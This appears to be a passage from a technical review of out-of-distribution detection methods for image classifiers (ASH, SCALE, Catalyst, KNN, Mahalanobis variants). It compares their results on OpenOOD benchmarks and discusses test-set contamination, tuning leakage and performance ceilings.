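ASH sets the threshold $t$ at a percentile of each image's own activations, so it needs no training data. ASH-S had an average FPR95 of 22.8% when it removed 90% of each image's activations, but 54.7% when it used one threshold for all images.

Even when Djurisic and colleagues replaced the surviving activations with random numbers between 0 and 10, FPR95 was 45.4%, still better than the energy score without ASH. They suggested that large networks produce redundant features and that pruning cleans them up, but they considered the question open and invited others to explain why the method works.

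### Which part of ASH did the work

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, separated the two steps. Their method, SCALE, computes the same factor as ASH-S but applies it to every activation:

$$h'_i = e^{r} h_i \quad \text{for all } i.$$

Suppose one picture has the five activations (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 3.0), with a spike at 3.0, and another has (0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2). Both sets add up to 5. If one class gives every feature a weight of 1 and another gives every feature a weight of 0, both pictures have logits of 5 and 0.

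ReAct with $c = 1$ turns the first vector into (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0), and its top logit falls to 3. The second picture's logit falls only to 4.7.

Suppose SCALE counts the top two activations as large. In the first picture they add up to 3.8, so $r = 5/3.8 = 1.32$ and $e^r = 3.7$. The scaled vector is (0.7, 1.5, 2.2, 3.0, 11.2), and the top logit is 18.6. In the second picture the top two add up to 2.3, so $r = 2.17$, $e^r = 8.8$ and the top logit is 44.0.

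| Energy score after | Picture with a spike | Picture with even activations |
|---|---|---|
| no change | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| ReAct | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| pruning alone (ASH-P) | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| pruning and scaling (ASH-S) | 14.2 | 20.2 |
| scaling alone (SCALE) | 18.6 | 44.0 |

ReAct and SCALE both give the picture with spiky activations a lower familiarity score than the one with even activations. Pruning alone reverses that order, because it removes a larger share of the even picture's total activation. In ASH-S, scaling outweighs this effect, but the relative gap between the two pictures' scores is smaller than in SCALE.

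The ratio $r$ measures how evenly the activation is spread over the features. SCALE multiplies each logit, excluding the last layer's offset, by $e^r$. When $e^r$ is large, SCALE's score is roughly the maximum logit times $e^r$. The exponential also matters, since using $r$ instead of $e^r$ in ASH-S raised its FPR95 from 22.8% to 36.7%.

The case for SCALE assumes that activations are normally distributed before the ReLU, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that $\mu/\sigma$ is higher for familiar pictures. A higher ratio makes the activations more even after the ReLU. If $\mu = \sigma$, the top 15% of activations hold 35% of the total, and $e^r$ is about 17. If $\mu = \sigma/2$, they hold 44%, and $e^r$ is about 10. Xu and colleagues found the expected difference in $\mu/\sigma$ between ImageNet and OOD pictures. Their evidence for the normal distribution is weaker, because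 their statistical test did not detect a departure from it on average, but this does not establish that there is none.

They also tested pruning and scaling separately on real images. As the percentile rose, AUROC fell steadily with pruning alone and rose with scaling alone, up to about the 85th percentile. ASH, which combines the two, scored in between.

The finding about pruning conflicts with the original ASH results. There, ASH-P removed 60% of the activations and raised average AUROC from 86.2% to 89.0%, and it also improved on plain energy for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Differences in test sets or settings may explain the disagreement. Both papers do agree that scaling brings most of the improvement, as these ResNet-50 results from Xu and colleagues also suggest (in %):

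| Method | FPR95, four original OOD sets | AUROC, near-OOD | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 58.4 | 75.9 | 76.2 |
| ReAct | 31.4 | 77.4 | 75.6 |
| ASH-S | 22.8 | 79.6 | 75.5 |
| SCALE | **20.1** | **81.4** | 76.2 |

However, SCALE's near-OOD result depends on the setup. When Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the ResNet-50 with ISH, a method that gives more weight to training images with a high $r$, SCALE's near-OOD AUROC rose to 84.0%. *AdaSCALE* (2025), which proposes an adaptive successor to SCALE, lists only 76.4% for SCALE on a ResNet-50 with ISH. This 7.6-point difference is larger than SCALE's advantage over energy in the table.

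### Statistics from before pooling

Pooling reduces each channel's 49 values to their average. A channel with a value of 1 everywhere and a channel with a single value of 49 therefore produce the same feature. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, use statistics of the channels from before this step. They take the mean, standard deviation or maximum of each channel, cap it at a threshold $c$ as in ReAct, and add up the results:

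$$\gamma = \sum_i \min(f_i, c), \qquad S^* = \gamma \, S,$$

where $f_i$ is the chosen statistic for channel $i$ and $S$ is an existing score such as energy.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, multiplying the energy score by the channel maxima cut FPR95 from 35.5% to 16.6%, averaged over six OOD sets. Using the channel means instead reduced it only to 24.9%, so the values from before pooling added information. Combining the maxima with ReAct lowered FPR95 to 13.2%, compared with 19.7% for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-100, the same combination reached 34.7%, compared with 48.1% for SCALE.

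On ImageNet, Catalyst with ReAct gave the ResNet-50 an FPR95 of 17.0%, compared with 21.9% for SCALE. The paper reports this as a 22.25% reduction, relative to SCALE's rate. This result, the best on ImageNet, used the channel means, which are the penultimate features. The improvement therefore came from multiplying the score by the total clipped activation, without any information from before pooling.

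Hassan and colleagues prove that multiplying each picture's score by $\gamma$ widens the average gap between familiar and unfamiliar pictures if $\gamma$ averages at least 1 in both groups, is on average no smaller for familiar pictures, and is uncorrelated with the original score. The last condition is doubtful, since $\gamma$ and the score are computed from the same activations. A wider gap also doesn't guarantee better detection. Setting $\gamma$ to 2 for every picture would meet all three conditions and double the gap, but it wouldn't change how the pictures are ranked.

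Catalyst improved only marginally on SCALE with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as a near-OOD pair. All the experiments used convolutional networks, and the paper leaves transformers to future work.

### What happens on transformers

The picture changes when the same methods run on other architectures. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, compare a ResNet-50 with two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, all of them ImageNet-1K classifiers (near-OOD AUROC in %):

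| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 76.02 | **73.52** | **76.75** |
| Energy | 75.89 | 62.41 | 73.23 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 69.26 | 75.64 |
| DICE | 73.08 | 65.42 | 48.46 |
| ASH | **78.17** | 53.21 | 46.47 |

ASH is the best of these methods on the ResNet-50, but it is close to chance on ViT-B/16 and below chance on Swin-T. On far-OOD pictures, its AUROC was 95.7% with the ResNet-50, 51.6% with ViT-B/16 and 44.6% with Swin-T, so the difficulty of near-OOD pictures doesn't explain the drop.

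The energy score is part of the problem on ViT-B/16, where it is 11 points below softmax even with unaltered features. ReAct recovers about 7 of those points, while ASH loses another 9. On Swin-T, energy is only 3.5 points below softmax, but ASH loses another 27. ReAct improves on energy in all three networks, so clipping does not share ASH's problem, although softmax still beats ReAct on both transformers.

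The most obvious difference is that standard versions of ViT and Swin don't apply a ReLU to the final features. The last operation before pooling or classification is layer normalisation, which centres the values around zero and rescales them. Many features are therefore negative, which affects ASH-S in two ways.

First, $r$ stops measuring evenness when activations can be negative. In a ReLU network it is always at least 1, because the large activations can't add up to more than the total. But if the activations are (−1.5, −0.5, 0.3, 0.7, 1.2) and the top two count as large, the total is 0.2 and the top two add up to 1.9, so $r = 0.11$ and the factor $e^r$ is 1.11. If the first value were −1.9, the total would be −0.2 and the factor 0.90. The ratio depends mainly on how nearly the positive and negative values cancel. SCALE uses the same ratio and would have the same problem.

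Second, pruning removes different information. ASH prunes by value rather than by magnitude, so in this example it deletes −1.5, the activation with the largest magnitude. Djurisic and colleagues justify this by noting that penultimate features are already non-negative, or that a later ReLU would delete the negative ones anyway. Neither reason applies to a network whose last layer uses negative features as evidence.

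Both consequences follow from the formulas, but the claim that they cause the collapse is a conjecture. In the ASH paper, Djurisic and colleagues applied ASH-S to a ResNet-50 before the ReLU of its last block, where activations can be negative. AUROC was still 92.1%, compared with 95.1% in the usual place, so negative values alone don't ruin the method. The loss of negative evidence remains a plausible cause on transformers, because the ResNet-50's ReLU would have removed those values anyway. Pruning a transformer's features by magnitude instead of by value would be a more direct test.

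A ReLU does not guarantee success either. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network whose penultimate features also follow a ReLU. With the setting that worked best on the ResNet-50, ASH-S lowered VGG-16's FPR95 only from 54.3% to 52.1%, while ASH-B with 65% pruning lowered it to 32.2%. At the same two settings, ASH-S did better than ASH-B on DenseNet-121, with an FPR95 of 30.3% compared with 47.1%.

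DICE's results are harder to explain by the sign of the features. ViT-B/16 and Swin-T both have signed features, yet DICE scores 3 points better than energy on one and 25 points worse on the other. Signed features could still cause problems for DICE, because a feature that matters greatly on individual images can average near zero. DICE would then rate its contribution as negligible and might remove its weights.

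Feature length is another possible explanation. Layer normalisation makes the vectors it processes more equal in length, which could remove the strong response to familiar images that the energy score relies on. This might help explain the energy score's weakness on ViT-B/16. It fits Swin less well, because Müller and Hein found widely varying feature lengths in SwinV2-B, a relative of Swin-T. No single property of transformer features accounts for all of these results.

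*Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) suggests that feature-shaping methods do poorly on some networks because they are fitted too closely to one kind of network. Methods that did better on convolutional networks tended to do worse on other architectures. On CIFAR, the methods as a group did worse than simple baselines, in contrast to ASH's original CIFAR results with a DenseNet. A shaping function with parameters tuned on in-distribution data performed well on all the ImageNet architectures compared.

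Changing a transformer's features can help if the change suits the network. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives a function that, like ReAct, alters each penultimate feature separately before the energy score is computed. On ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16, this function had the lowest false positive rate of the methods compared.

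## How do the detectors compare on the standard benchmarks?

Two papers can report very different results for the same detector, as happened with SCALE on a ResNet-50, partly because their tests differ. Zhang and colleagues compared the datasets used in more than 100 papers from the main machine-learning and computer-vision conferences and found no consistent pattern in the choice of OOD data. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, add that some papers gave results only for datasets on which their method did well. Others relied on tests where scores were already above 99% and a gain of 0.2 points means little. Papers that used the same datasets sometimes prepared the images differently.

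Tuning also made the detectors harder to compare, because the settings for ODIN and the original Mahalanobis detector were chosen using images from each test set. Zhang and colleagues criticise the same practice in OpenGAN, which trains a second network to tell the classifier's features from artificial ones. When they tuned OpenGAN on separate data, its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 53.7%, close to chance, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points between training runs.

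### Two versions of one benchmark

OpenOOD is a shared codebase with fixed test sets. Its first version, from 2022, contained nine benchmarks: one for anomaly detection, four for open-set recognition and four for OOD detection. Yang and colleagues ran 35 methods on them. For methods with a setting to tune, they tried five common values and kept the one with the best AUROC on validation data. They ran each method only once, which they call the main weakness of the results.

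Version 1.5 followed in 2023, and a journal published the full paper in 2024. It has four benchmarks for standard OOD detection:

| Training data | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | handwritten digits, house numbers, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out TinyImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | as for CIFAR-10 | as for CIFAR-10 |
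| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | held-out OpenImage-O images |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | as for ImageNet-200 | as for ImageNet-200 |

OpenImage-O is a selection from a large general collection of photographs. Zhang and colleagues removed some images that showed training classes, including 1,203 from TinyImageNet. They divided the OOD test sets for CIFAR into near-OOD and far-OOD by content, but divided those for ImageNet by how difficult they were for detectors. Each group's score is the unweighted average over its datasets, so NINCO, with 5,879 images, counts as much as SSB-hard, with 49,000.

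The benchmark also reserves 1,000 of the CIFAR test images and 5,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as in-distribution data for tuning. Each method uses the setting with the best AUROC on the reserved images. The tuning images aren't reused for testing, but the tuning and test data aren't independent, because in all four benchmarks the OOD images for tuning come from the same source as one of the test sets.

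Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and reported the mean and standard deviation over the three networks. For ImageNet-1K they used a single public ResNet-50, so those results have no standard deviation. They also ran some detectors on two public transformers.

The change of version matters most for ImageNet-1K. In version 1, the near-OOD group consisted of iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O and a set of pictures of plant and animal species. KNN, the nearest-neighbour detector, led the post-hoc methods on this group with an AUROC of 80.8%, compared with 69.3% for the maximum softmax probability. On the near-OOD sets of version 1.5, KNN falls below the maximum softmax probability, with 71.1% against 76.0%. Both versions used a ResNet-50, so a near-OOD score for ImageNet is hard to interpret without the version number.

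Results also changed where the test sets stayed the same. Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier with OOD examples, had a near-OOD AUROC of 76.4% on CIFAR-10 in version 1 and 94.8% in version 1.5. For version 1, Yang and colleagues used all of TinyImageNet as the OOD training examples and noted that the method was not tuned for such data. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues replaced these examples with images from 597 ImageNet classes that don't appear in the tests.

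### The project today

OpenOOD's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has six rankings. Four match the standard benchmarks, and two add familiar objects with an altered appearance to the ImageNet tests. Researchers can add a result by opening an issue in the code repository. The leaderboard's last news item dates from June 2023, but the codebase has kept growing. GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, an automatic copy of the project's documentation from June 2026, lists more than 60 methods, including SCALE and AdaSCALE but not Mahalanobis++.

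Version 1.5 was still the latest release in June 2026, although Zhang and colleagues planned a version 2 that would extend the benchmark to object detection, image segmentation and language. *OpenHAIV* (2025) describes *OpenOOD-VLM*, a separate extension for models that combine images with text.

The OpenOOD code lets anyone test a classifier in a few lines and downloads the test images automatically. According to its repository, the automatic search for settings on the validation images is off by default. Two people who run the same method with the same code can therefore get different scores if only one of them turns the search on.

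### Ten detectors on three classifiers

The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for ten detectors. The CIFAR-10 results with a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet-1K results with a ResNet-50 come from Zhang and colleagues. The results for the transformer ViT-B/16 come from Shin and Kim, who compared 18 detectors on the same ImageNet test sets.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
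|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 | 73.5 | 86.0 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 | 68.3 | 83.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 | 62.4 | 79.0 |
| GradNorm | 54.9 | 57.6 | 73.0 | 90.3 | 39.3 | 41.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 79.0 | 92.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 | **80.0** | 92.6 |
| KNN | **90.6** | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
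| ViM | 88.7 | **93.5** | 72.1 | 92.7 | 77.0 | **92.9** |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 | 69.3 | 85.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | **78.2** | **95.7** | 53.2 | 51.6 |

No detector is best in every setting. KNN leads on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 but scores five points below softmax on the ResNet-50. ASH leads on the ResNet-50 but is close to chance on the ViT-B/16 transformer, whose features don't suit it. The Mahalanobis score ranks last on the ResNet-50 but near the top on the transformer.

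Zhang and colleagues tested 19 post-hoc detectors on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. The detectors' near-OOD rankings on the two benchmarks have a rank correlation of only 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Part of that correlation comes from a few methods that do badly on both, so a good result on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that a method will work on ImageNet.

The number of classes may be part of the reason. On near-OOD pictures, the leads of KNN and ASH over softmax, in points of AUROC, change steadily from one benchmark to the next:

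| Detector | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100) | ImageNet-200 (200) | ImageNet-1K (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | +2.6 | −0.1 | −1.8 | −4.9 |
| ASH | −12.8 | −2.1 | −1.0 | +2.2 |

The first three benchmarks use the same kind of network, so the switch from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 can't explain the whole trend. But the benchmarks also differ in image size and test sets, and KNN is slightly ahead of softmax on ViT-B/16, which also has 1,000 classes. The number of classes can therefore be only one of several influences.

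Of the 17 detectors other than softmax in Shin and Kim's comparison, only GEN and the relative Mahalanobis score beat softmax on both near-OOD and far-OOD pictures with all three networks, the ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. GEN's near-OOD AUROCs were 76.9%, 76.3% and 79.0%, respectively. Mahalanobis++ had the highest average far-OOD AUROC over the three networks, at 94.0%, but its near-OOD AUROC on the ResNet-50 was 74.7%, lower than softmax's. However, the relative Mahalanobis score falls just short of softmax on near-OOD pictures for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

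On ImageNet, detectors have improved mostly on far-OOD pictures. With the ResNet-50, softmax ranks a random pair of one familiar and one far-OOD picture in the wrong order 14.8% of the time, compared with 4.3% for ASH. For near-OOD pictures, the error rate falls only from 24.0% to 21.8%. ViM's error rate is 7 points lower than softmax's on far-OOD pictures but 4 points higher on near-OOD ones.

Results on ImageNet-200 are similar. ASH raises far-OOD AUROC from 90.1% to 93.9%, but on near-OOD images only one post-hoc detector, temperature scaling, beats softmax, and only by 0.4 points. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier researchers designed and tested their methods mainly on far-OOD datasets, which, along with the difficulty of the task, may have slowed near-OOD progress.

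The CIFAR results are less clear-cut. On CIFAR-10, the best post-hoc gains over softmax are almost equal, at 2.6 points for near-OOD and 2.8 for far-OOD. On CIFAR-100, softmax scores higher on the near-OOD sets (80.3%) than on the far-OOD sets (77.8%), so images that look less like the training data to a person are not always easier to detect.

At a fixed threshold, near-OOD performance is poor for every method. Across the 18 detectors and three ImageNet networks, the lowest near-OOD FPR95 was 63%, from ASH on the ResNet-50. The relative Mahalanobis score on ViT-B/16 had a higher AUROC but a slightly worse FPR95 of 66%.

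Retraining the network helped on small datasets. With CIFAR-10, RotPred, which also trains the network to recognise how far a picture has been rotated, reached 92.7% on near-OOD and 96.6% on far-OOD pictures, two and three points above the best post-hoc scores. On ImageNet-1K it reached 76.5% and 90.0%, below ASH on both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the more complicated training may need larger networks or more time. Changing only the training images worked better on ImageNet-1K, where ASH reached 82.2% on near-OOD pictures with a ResNet-50 trained on augmented images.

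### When familiar objects look different

The standard benchmarks contain no covariate shift among the in-distribution images. Zhang and colleagues therefore added "full-spectrum" benchmarks, in which blurred or noisy photographs, drawings and other renditions of the training classes count as in-distribution.

Most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K. Softmax fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and GradNorm from 73.0% to 62.7%. MOS, which trains the classifier with groups of related classes, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

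Zhang and colleagues regard this as a serious failure, because a person wouldn't call a blurry dog unknown and flagging it discards a label that might have been right. But the ResNet-50 labels only 54% of the enlarged in-distribution set correctly, compared with 76% of the ordinary set. Some of the false alarms must therefore be on pictures it mislabels, where a warning is useful even if the object is familiar.

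### Time and memory

Zhang and colleagues timed the detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50. They report that softmax, the maximum logit and ReAct added almost no time to the normal forward pass, while others, including KNN and ASH, could take orders of magnitude longer.

Later measurements don't support this for ASH. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) timed ASH, ViM and KNN against the energy score in four settings. ASH took 0.92 to 1.15 times as long as the energy score, ViM 0.99 to 1.04 times, and KNN 1.04 to 1.26 times. KNN's overhead was largest with small networks, whose forward pass is very fast.

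Operation counts also suggest that ASH should add little computation. Its main extra step is finding the largest activations, which *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) estimates at about $P \log k$ operations for $P$ features, of which ASH keeps $k$. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 10% kept, that is roughly 16,000 operations, compared with about 4 billion multiplications in the network. The slow result is therefore probably due to the implementation.

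Other published timings have the same weakness. In version 1 of OpenOOD, the CIFAR-100 benchmark took 77 seconds with softmax, 56 with ViM, 85 with KNN, 267 with ODIN and 996 with GradNorm. ViM computes everything that softmax does and more, so it can't really be faster. Most of GradNorm's time was also avoidable, because its last-layer score doesn't need a backward pass.

Timings for the Mahalanobis score vary most, partly because the name covers several methods. *XOOD* (2022) found that the original detector took about 14 times as long as softmax in one test on a ResNet-34 and 19 times as long in another. *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports 1.18 times the duration of a forward pass on a ResNet-50 and 2.12 times on ViT-B/16, but notes that faster implementations may exist. The version that uses only the penultimate features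 needs very little extra arithmetic.

Only KNN has to keep the features of the training pictures after setup, although Zhang and colleagues group it with the Mahalanobis score as a method that needs a lot of memory. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) points out that the memory needed for the Mahalanobis score doesn't depend on the number of training pictures. Storing each feature value in two bytes instead of four halves KNN's memory use, and keeping features from only a sample of the pictures reduces it further. Zhang and colleagues also warn that stored features can reveal information about the training pictures to an attacker.

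### Checking a new claim against the record

A new detector's benchmark score is hard to interpret without knowing how much OOD data was used to fit the detector. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much such data can inflate results. They first fitted each detector on half the pictures from one OOD dataset and tested it on the other half. They then fitted it on pictures from every OOD dataset in the benchmark except the one used for testing. The second procedure is closer to real use, because an operator can't know where future OOD inputs will come from.

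Their reference score, VarRatio, needs no OOD data. It combines the same two quantities as MahaVar, but as a ratio, which removes the constant $\alpha$:

$$S_{\text{VarRatio}} = \log \min_c d_c(\hat h) - \log \mathrm{Var}_c\bigl[d_c(\hat h)\bigr],$$

where $d_c(\hat h)$ is the Mahalanobis distance from the normalised features to class $c$, and a high value means unfamiliar. VarRatio improved on Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks. The table shows what fitting added, as average AUROCs in % over 11 ImageNet networks and 6 CIFAR-100 networks:

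| Fitted to OOD data | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, other datasets | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Weights for 13 distance-based measures | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Weights for all the features | **98.91** | **91.65** | **94.51** | 74.70 |

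A detector with fitted weights for all the features looks almost perfect on ImageNet when it has been fitted on pictures from the test dataset, but most of the gain disappears when it hasn't. On CIFAR-100 it ends up six points worse than the score with no fitting. Testing on new pictures from the same dataset doesn't reveal the problem, because a detector that has learned to recognise pictures of textures, for example, will also recognise new ones.

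The explanation is geometric. A linear detector learns the direction from the average familiar picture to the average picture in the OOD dataset. Let $\Delta$ be this displacement, measured in units of the spread of the data, and $\theta$ the angle between it and the average displacement of the other OOD datasets. The separation lost by fitting on the others is then

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

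Lee and Kang found that the cosine averaged 0.91 for measures that don't depend on which class a picture is close to, and 0.42 for measures that do. For a displacement of length 2, fitting on the dataset used in the test gives an AUROC of 92%. Fitting on the other datasets gives 90% with the first kind of measure and 72% with the second. Two OOD datasets can lie near different classes, so a detector that has learned from one of them which classes indicate OOD inputs makes mistakes on the other.

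Under OpenOOD's rules, Lee and Kang tuned a single constant on the designated validation set and got nearly the same AUROC as when they held out the test dataset. The 

AUROC was 89.40% compared with 89.41% on ImageNet, and 80.74% compared with 80.73% on CIFAR-100. A paper that tunes one number this way therefore deserves more trust than one that trains a detector on OOD images, even if both keep the individual test images separate.

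Small improvements also need scrutiny because the same detector can score differently in different papers. Shin and Kim measured a near-OOD AUROC of 68.6% for KNN on the ResNet-50, while Zhang and colleagues measured 71.1% on the same test sets. This 2.5-point difference is larger than ASH's whole near-OOD lead over softmax. If a paper's baselines score well below other published results, its improvement may come from a weak baseline.

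Repeated training runs make it easier to judge differences between detectors on the smaller datasets. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation across three runs was 0.25 points for softmax and 2.4 for the Mahalanobis score. The post-hoc detectors share the same three networks, so the most informative comparison is whether one detector beats another on each network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compares 22 scores, using five training runs per setting and statistical tests of whether the differences in rank exceed chance.

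A detector can have a higher overall average than another and still do worse on near-OOD pictures. ImageNet-1K has two near-OOD sets and three far-OOD sets, so far-OOD detection gets 60% of the weight in an average over all five. On CIFAR-10 it gets two-thirds. In Shin and Kim's results for the ResNet-50, ViM has a higher overall AUROC than softmax (84.4% against 81.6%) but is four points worse on near-OOD pictures.

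## How far can the benchmark scores be trusted?

An OOD test set should contain none of the training classes. This is hard to ensure for ImageNet-1K, whose 1,000 classes include hay, plates and seashores. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein looked through 400 random pictures from each of eleven common test sets. Many contained an object from a training class, sometimes only in the background.

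### Familiar objects in the test sets

| Test set | Pictures showing a training class (%) |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
| Species | 57.0 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5 |

Some of this contamination comes from the class lists. Places has a class called hayfield, although hay is an ImageNet-1K class. Several other sets, including SSB-hard, draw on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. Its classes follow WordNet, a tree of word meanings in which two classes can be far apart even though their images show the same thing. For example, the police dog class has no link to any other dog class, but it mostly contains German shepherds. Other contamination is accidental, as when a picture of a table knife also shows a plate, or a picture of stripes shows a zebra.

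The figures are estimates from samples. For SSB-hard, a sample of 400 gives a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Bitterwolf and his co-authors also ignored unclear pictures, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

Contamination can penalise the better classifier. In a picture of an otherwise empty desert road, a vision transformer recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet-1K class, and its confidence was high enough for a softmax detector to accept the picture. The benchmark counts this as an error, but it counts the low confidence of a weaker ResNet-50, which recognised nothing in the picture, as a success.

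Removing the contaminated pictures greatly lowered the measured error of a vision transformer (FPR95 in %, here the share of test pictures accepted):

| Test set | Softmax, all pictures | Softmax, cleaned | Mahalanobis, all pictures | Mahalanobis, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 39.9 | 58.3 | 32.0 |
| Species | 66.2 | 40.7 | 49.5 | 16.3 |

On Places, the two detectors scored almost the same before the dataset was cleaned and 8 points apart afterwards. On Species, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector seemed to get wrong did contain an object from a training class.

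### How NINCO was built

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult test set requires checking every image by hand, because an automatic filter would have to solve the same problem the set is meant to test. They built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) in two stages.

They first chose 64 classes, 35 from Species and the rest from collections of food, household objects, scenes and other photographs. They checked WordNet's definitions, biological taxonomies and Wikipedia to make sure that each class fell outside every ImageNet-1K class. They read the ImageNet labels broadly. For instance, one ImageNet-1K class has both "orangutan" and the scientific name of the Bornean species among its keywords. They excluded the Sumatran orangutan because it matches the first keyword, even though it doesn't match the second.

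They then inspected each picture themselves, with a vision transformer's five most likely ImageNet labels shown beside it as a reminder. They removed any picture with a training-class object even partly in view, any doubtful case, and any picture that didn't show the intended OOD object, such as a photograph of animal tracks. This left 5,879 pictures. They also released 2,715 cleaned pictures from the eleven older test sets and a separate group of synthetic images, such as plain black squares.

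NINCO's classes were deliberately chosen to be varied and challenging, so a detector's average score on NINCO doesn't estimate how well it would do on unfamiliar pictures in general. The displayed labels may also have made it easier to overlook objects that the transformer missed.

Detector rankings on NINCO differ from those on the older sets. With one vision transformer, ViM ranked first on the older sets and the relative Mahalanobis score sixth. On NINCO, the plain Mahalanobis score came first, with an FPR95 of 27.5% averaged over the classes, followed by the relative score at 31.2% and ViM at 32.6%. Cleaning probably explains only part of this change, because NINCO also contains different images. On the cleaned samples from the older sets, ViM and the plain Mahalanobis score tied at 22.4%, and the relative score came third.

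### What a perfect detector could score

The contamination of SSB-hard matters most for near-OOD results, because SSB-hard is one of only two near-OOD sets in OpenOOD's ImageNet tests. Suppose a detector separates every truly OOD picture from every ID picture, and the contaminated pictures score like ordinary ID pictures. If $c$ is the contaminated share, a random test picture is truly OOD with probability $1-c$ and always ranks correctly. Otherwise it ranks correctly half the time. The detector therefore reaches

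$$\text{AUROC} = (1-c) + \tfrac12 c = 1 - \tfrac{c}{2}, \qquad \text{FPR95} = 0.95\,c .$$

With $c = 0.416$, this perfect detector gets an AUROC of 79% and an FPR95 of 40%.

That FPR95 is the share of OOD pictures accepted as ID. Under the opposite convention, it is the share of ID pictures flagged as OOD when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD test set. Only 58.4% of that set is truly OOD, so even a perfect detector would have to flag 88% of the contaminated pictures to reach 95%. Because it would score those pictures like any other ID pictures, it would also flag 88% of all ID pictures, which gives an FPR95 of 88%.

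The ceiling is approximate for two reasons. The margin of error on the contaminated share alone puts the AUROC ceiling anywhere from about 77% to 82%. More importantly, contaminated pictures don't score exactly like ordinary ID pictures, since the familiar object may be small, partly hidden or next to something unfamiliar. The FPR95 figures for Places and Species imply that the vision transformer's detectors accepted roughly 73% to 86% of the contaminated pictures, compared with 95% of ordinary ID pictures. A detector can therefore exceed the ceiling by flagging pictures that show a training class, which is an error under the strict definition.

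For the far-OOD datasets iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, the formula gives an average ceiling of 94.5%, or 95.4% if four Textures classes that overlap with ImageNet-1K are removed. ASH reached 95.7% with a ResNet-50. Sampling error could account for a gap this small, but the result shows that the ceiling isn't a strict limit.

Contamination can still inflate a measured error rate, because a detector should accept the contaminated pictures but is marked wrong for doing so. In Müller and Hein's tests with SwinV2-B, the energy score accepted 47.8% of SSB-hard. Its error rate on the truly OOD pictures was only 14% if it accepted 95% of the contaminated ones, or 28% if it accepted 75% of them. Either way, much of the measured error came from contaminated pictures.

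SSB-hard is still used. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) includes it as a near-OOD test, and *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in machine learning, describes SSB-hard's classes as disjoint from those of ImageNet-1K.

### Near and far by measured difficulty

Zhang and colleagues divided ImageNet's test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD groups by how well existing detectors did on them, because they found it hard to judge by meaning which pictures were close to 1,000 varied classes. The finding that detectors do worse on the near-OOD group is therefore circular, and can't show that resemblance to the training classes causes the difficulty.

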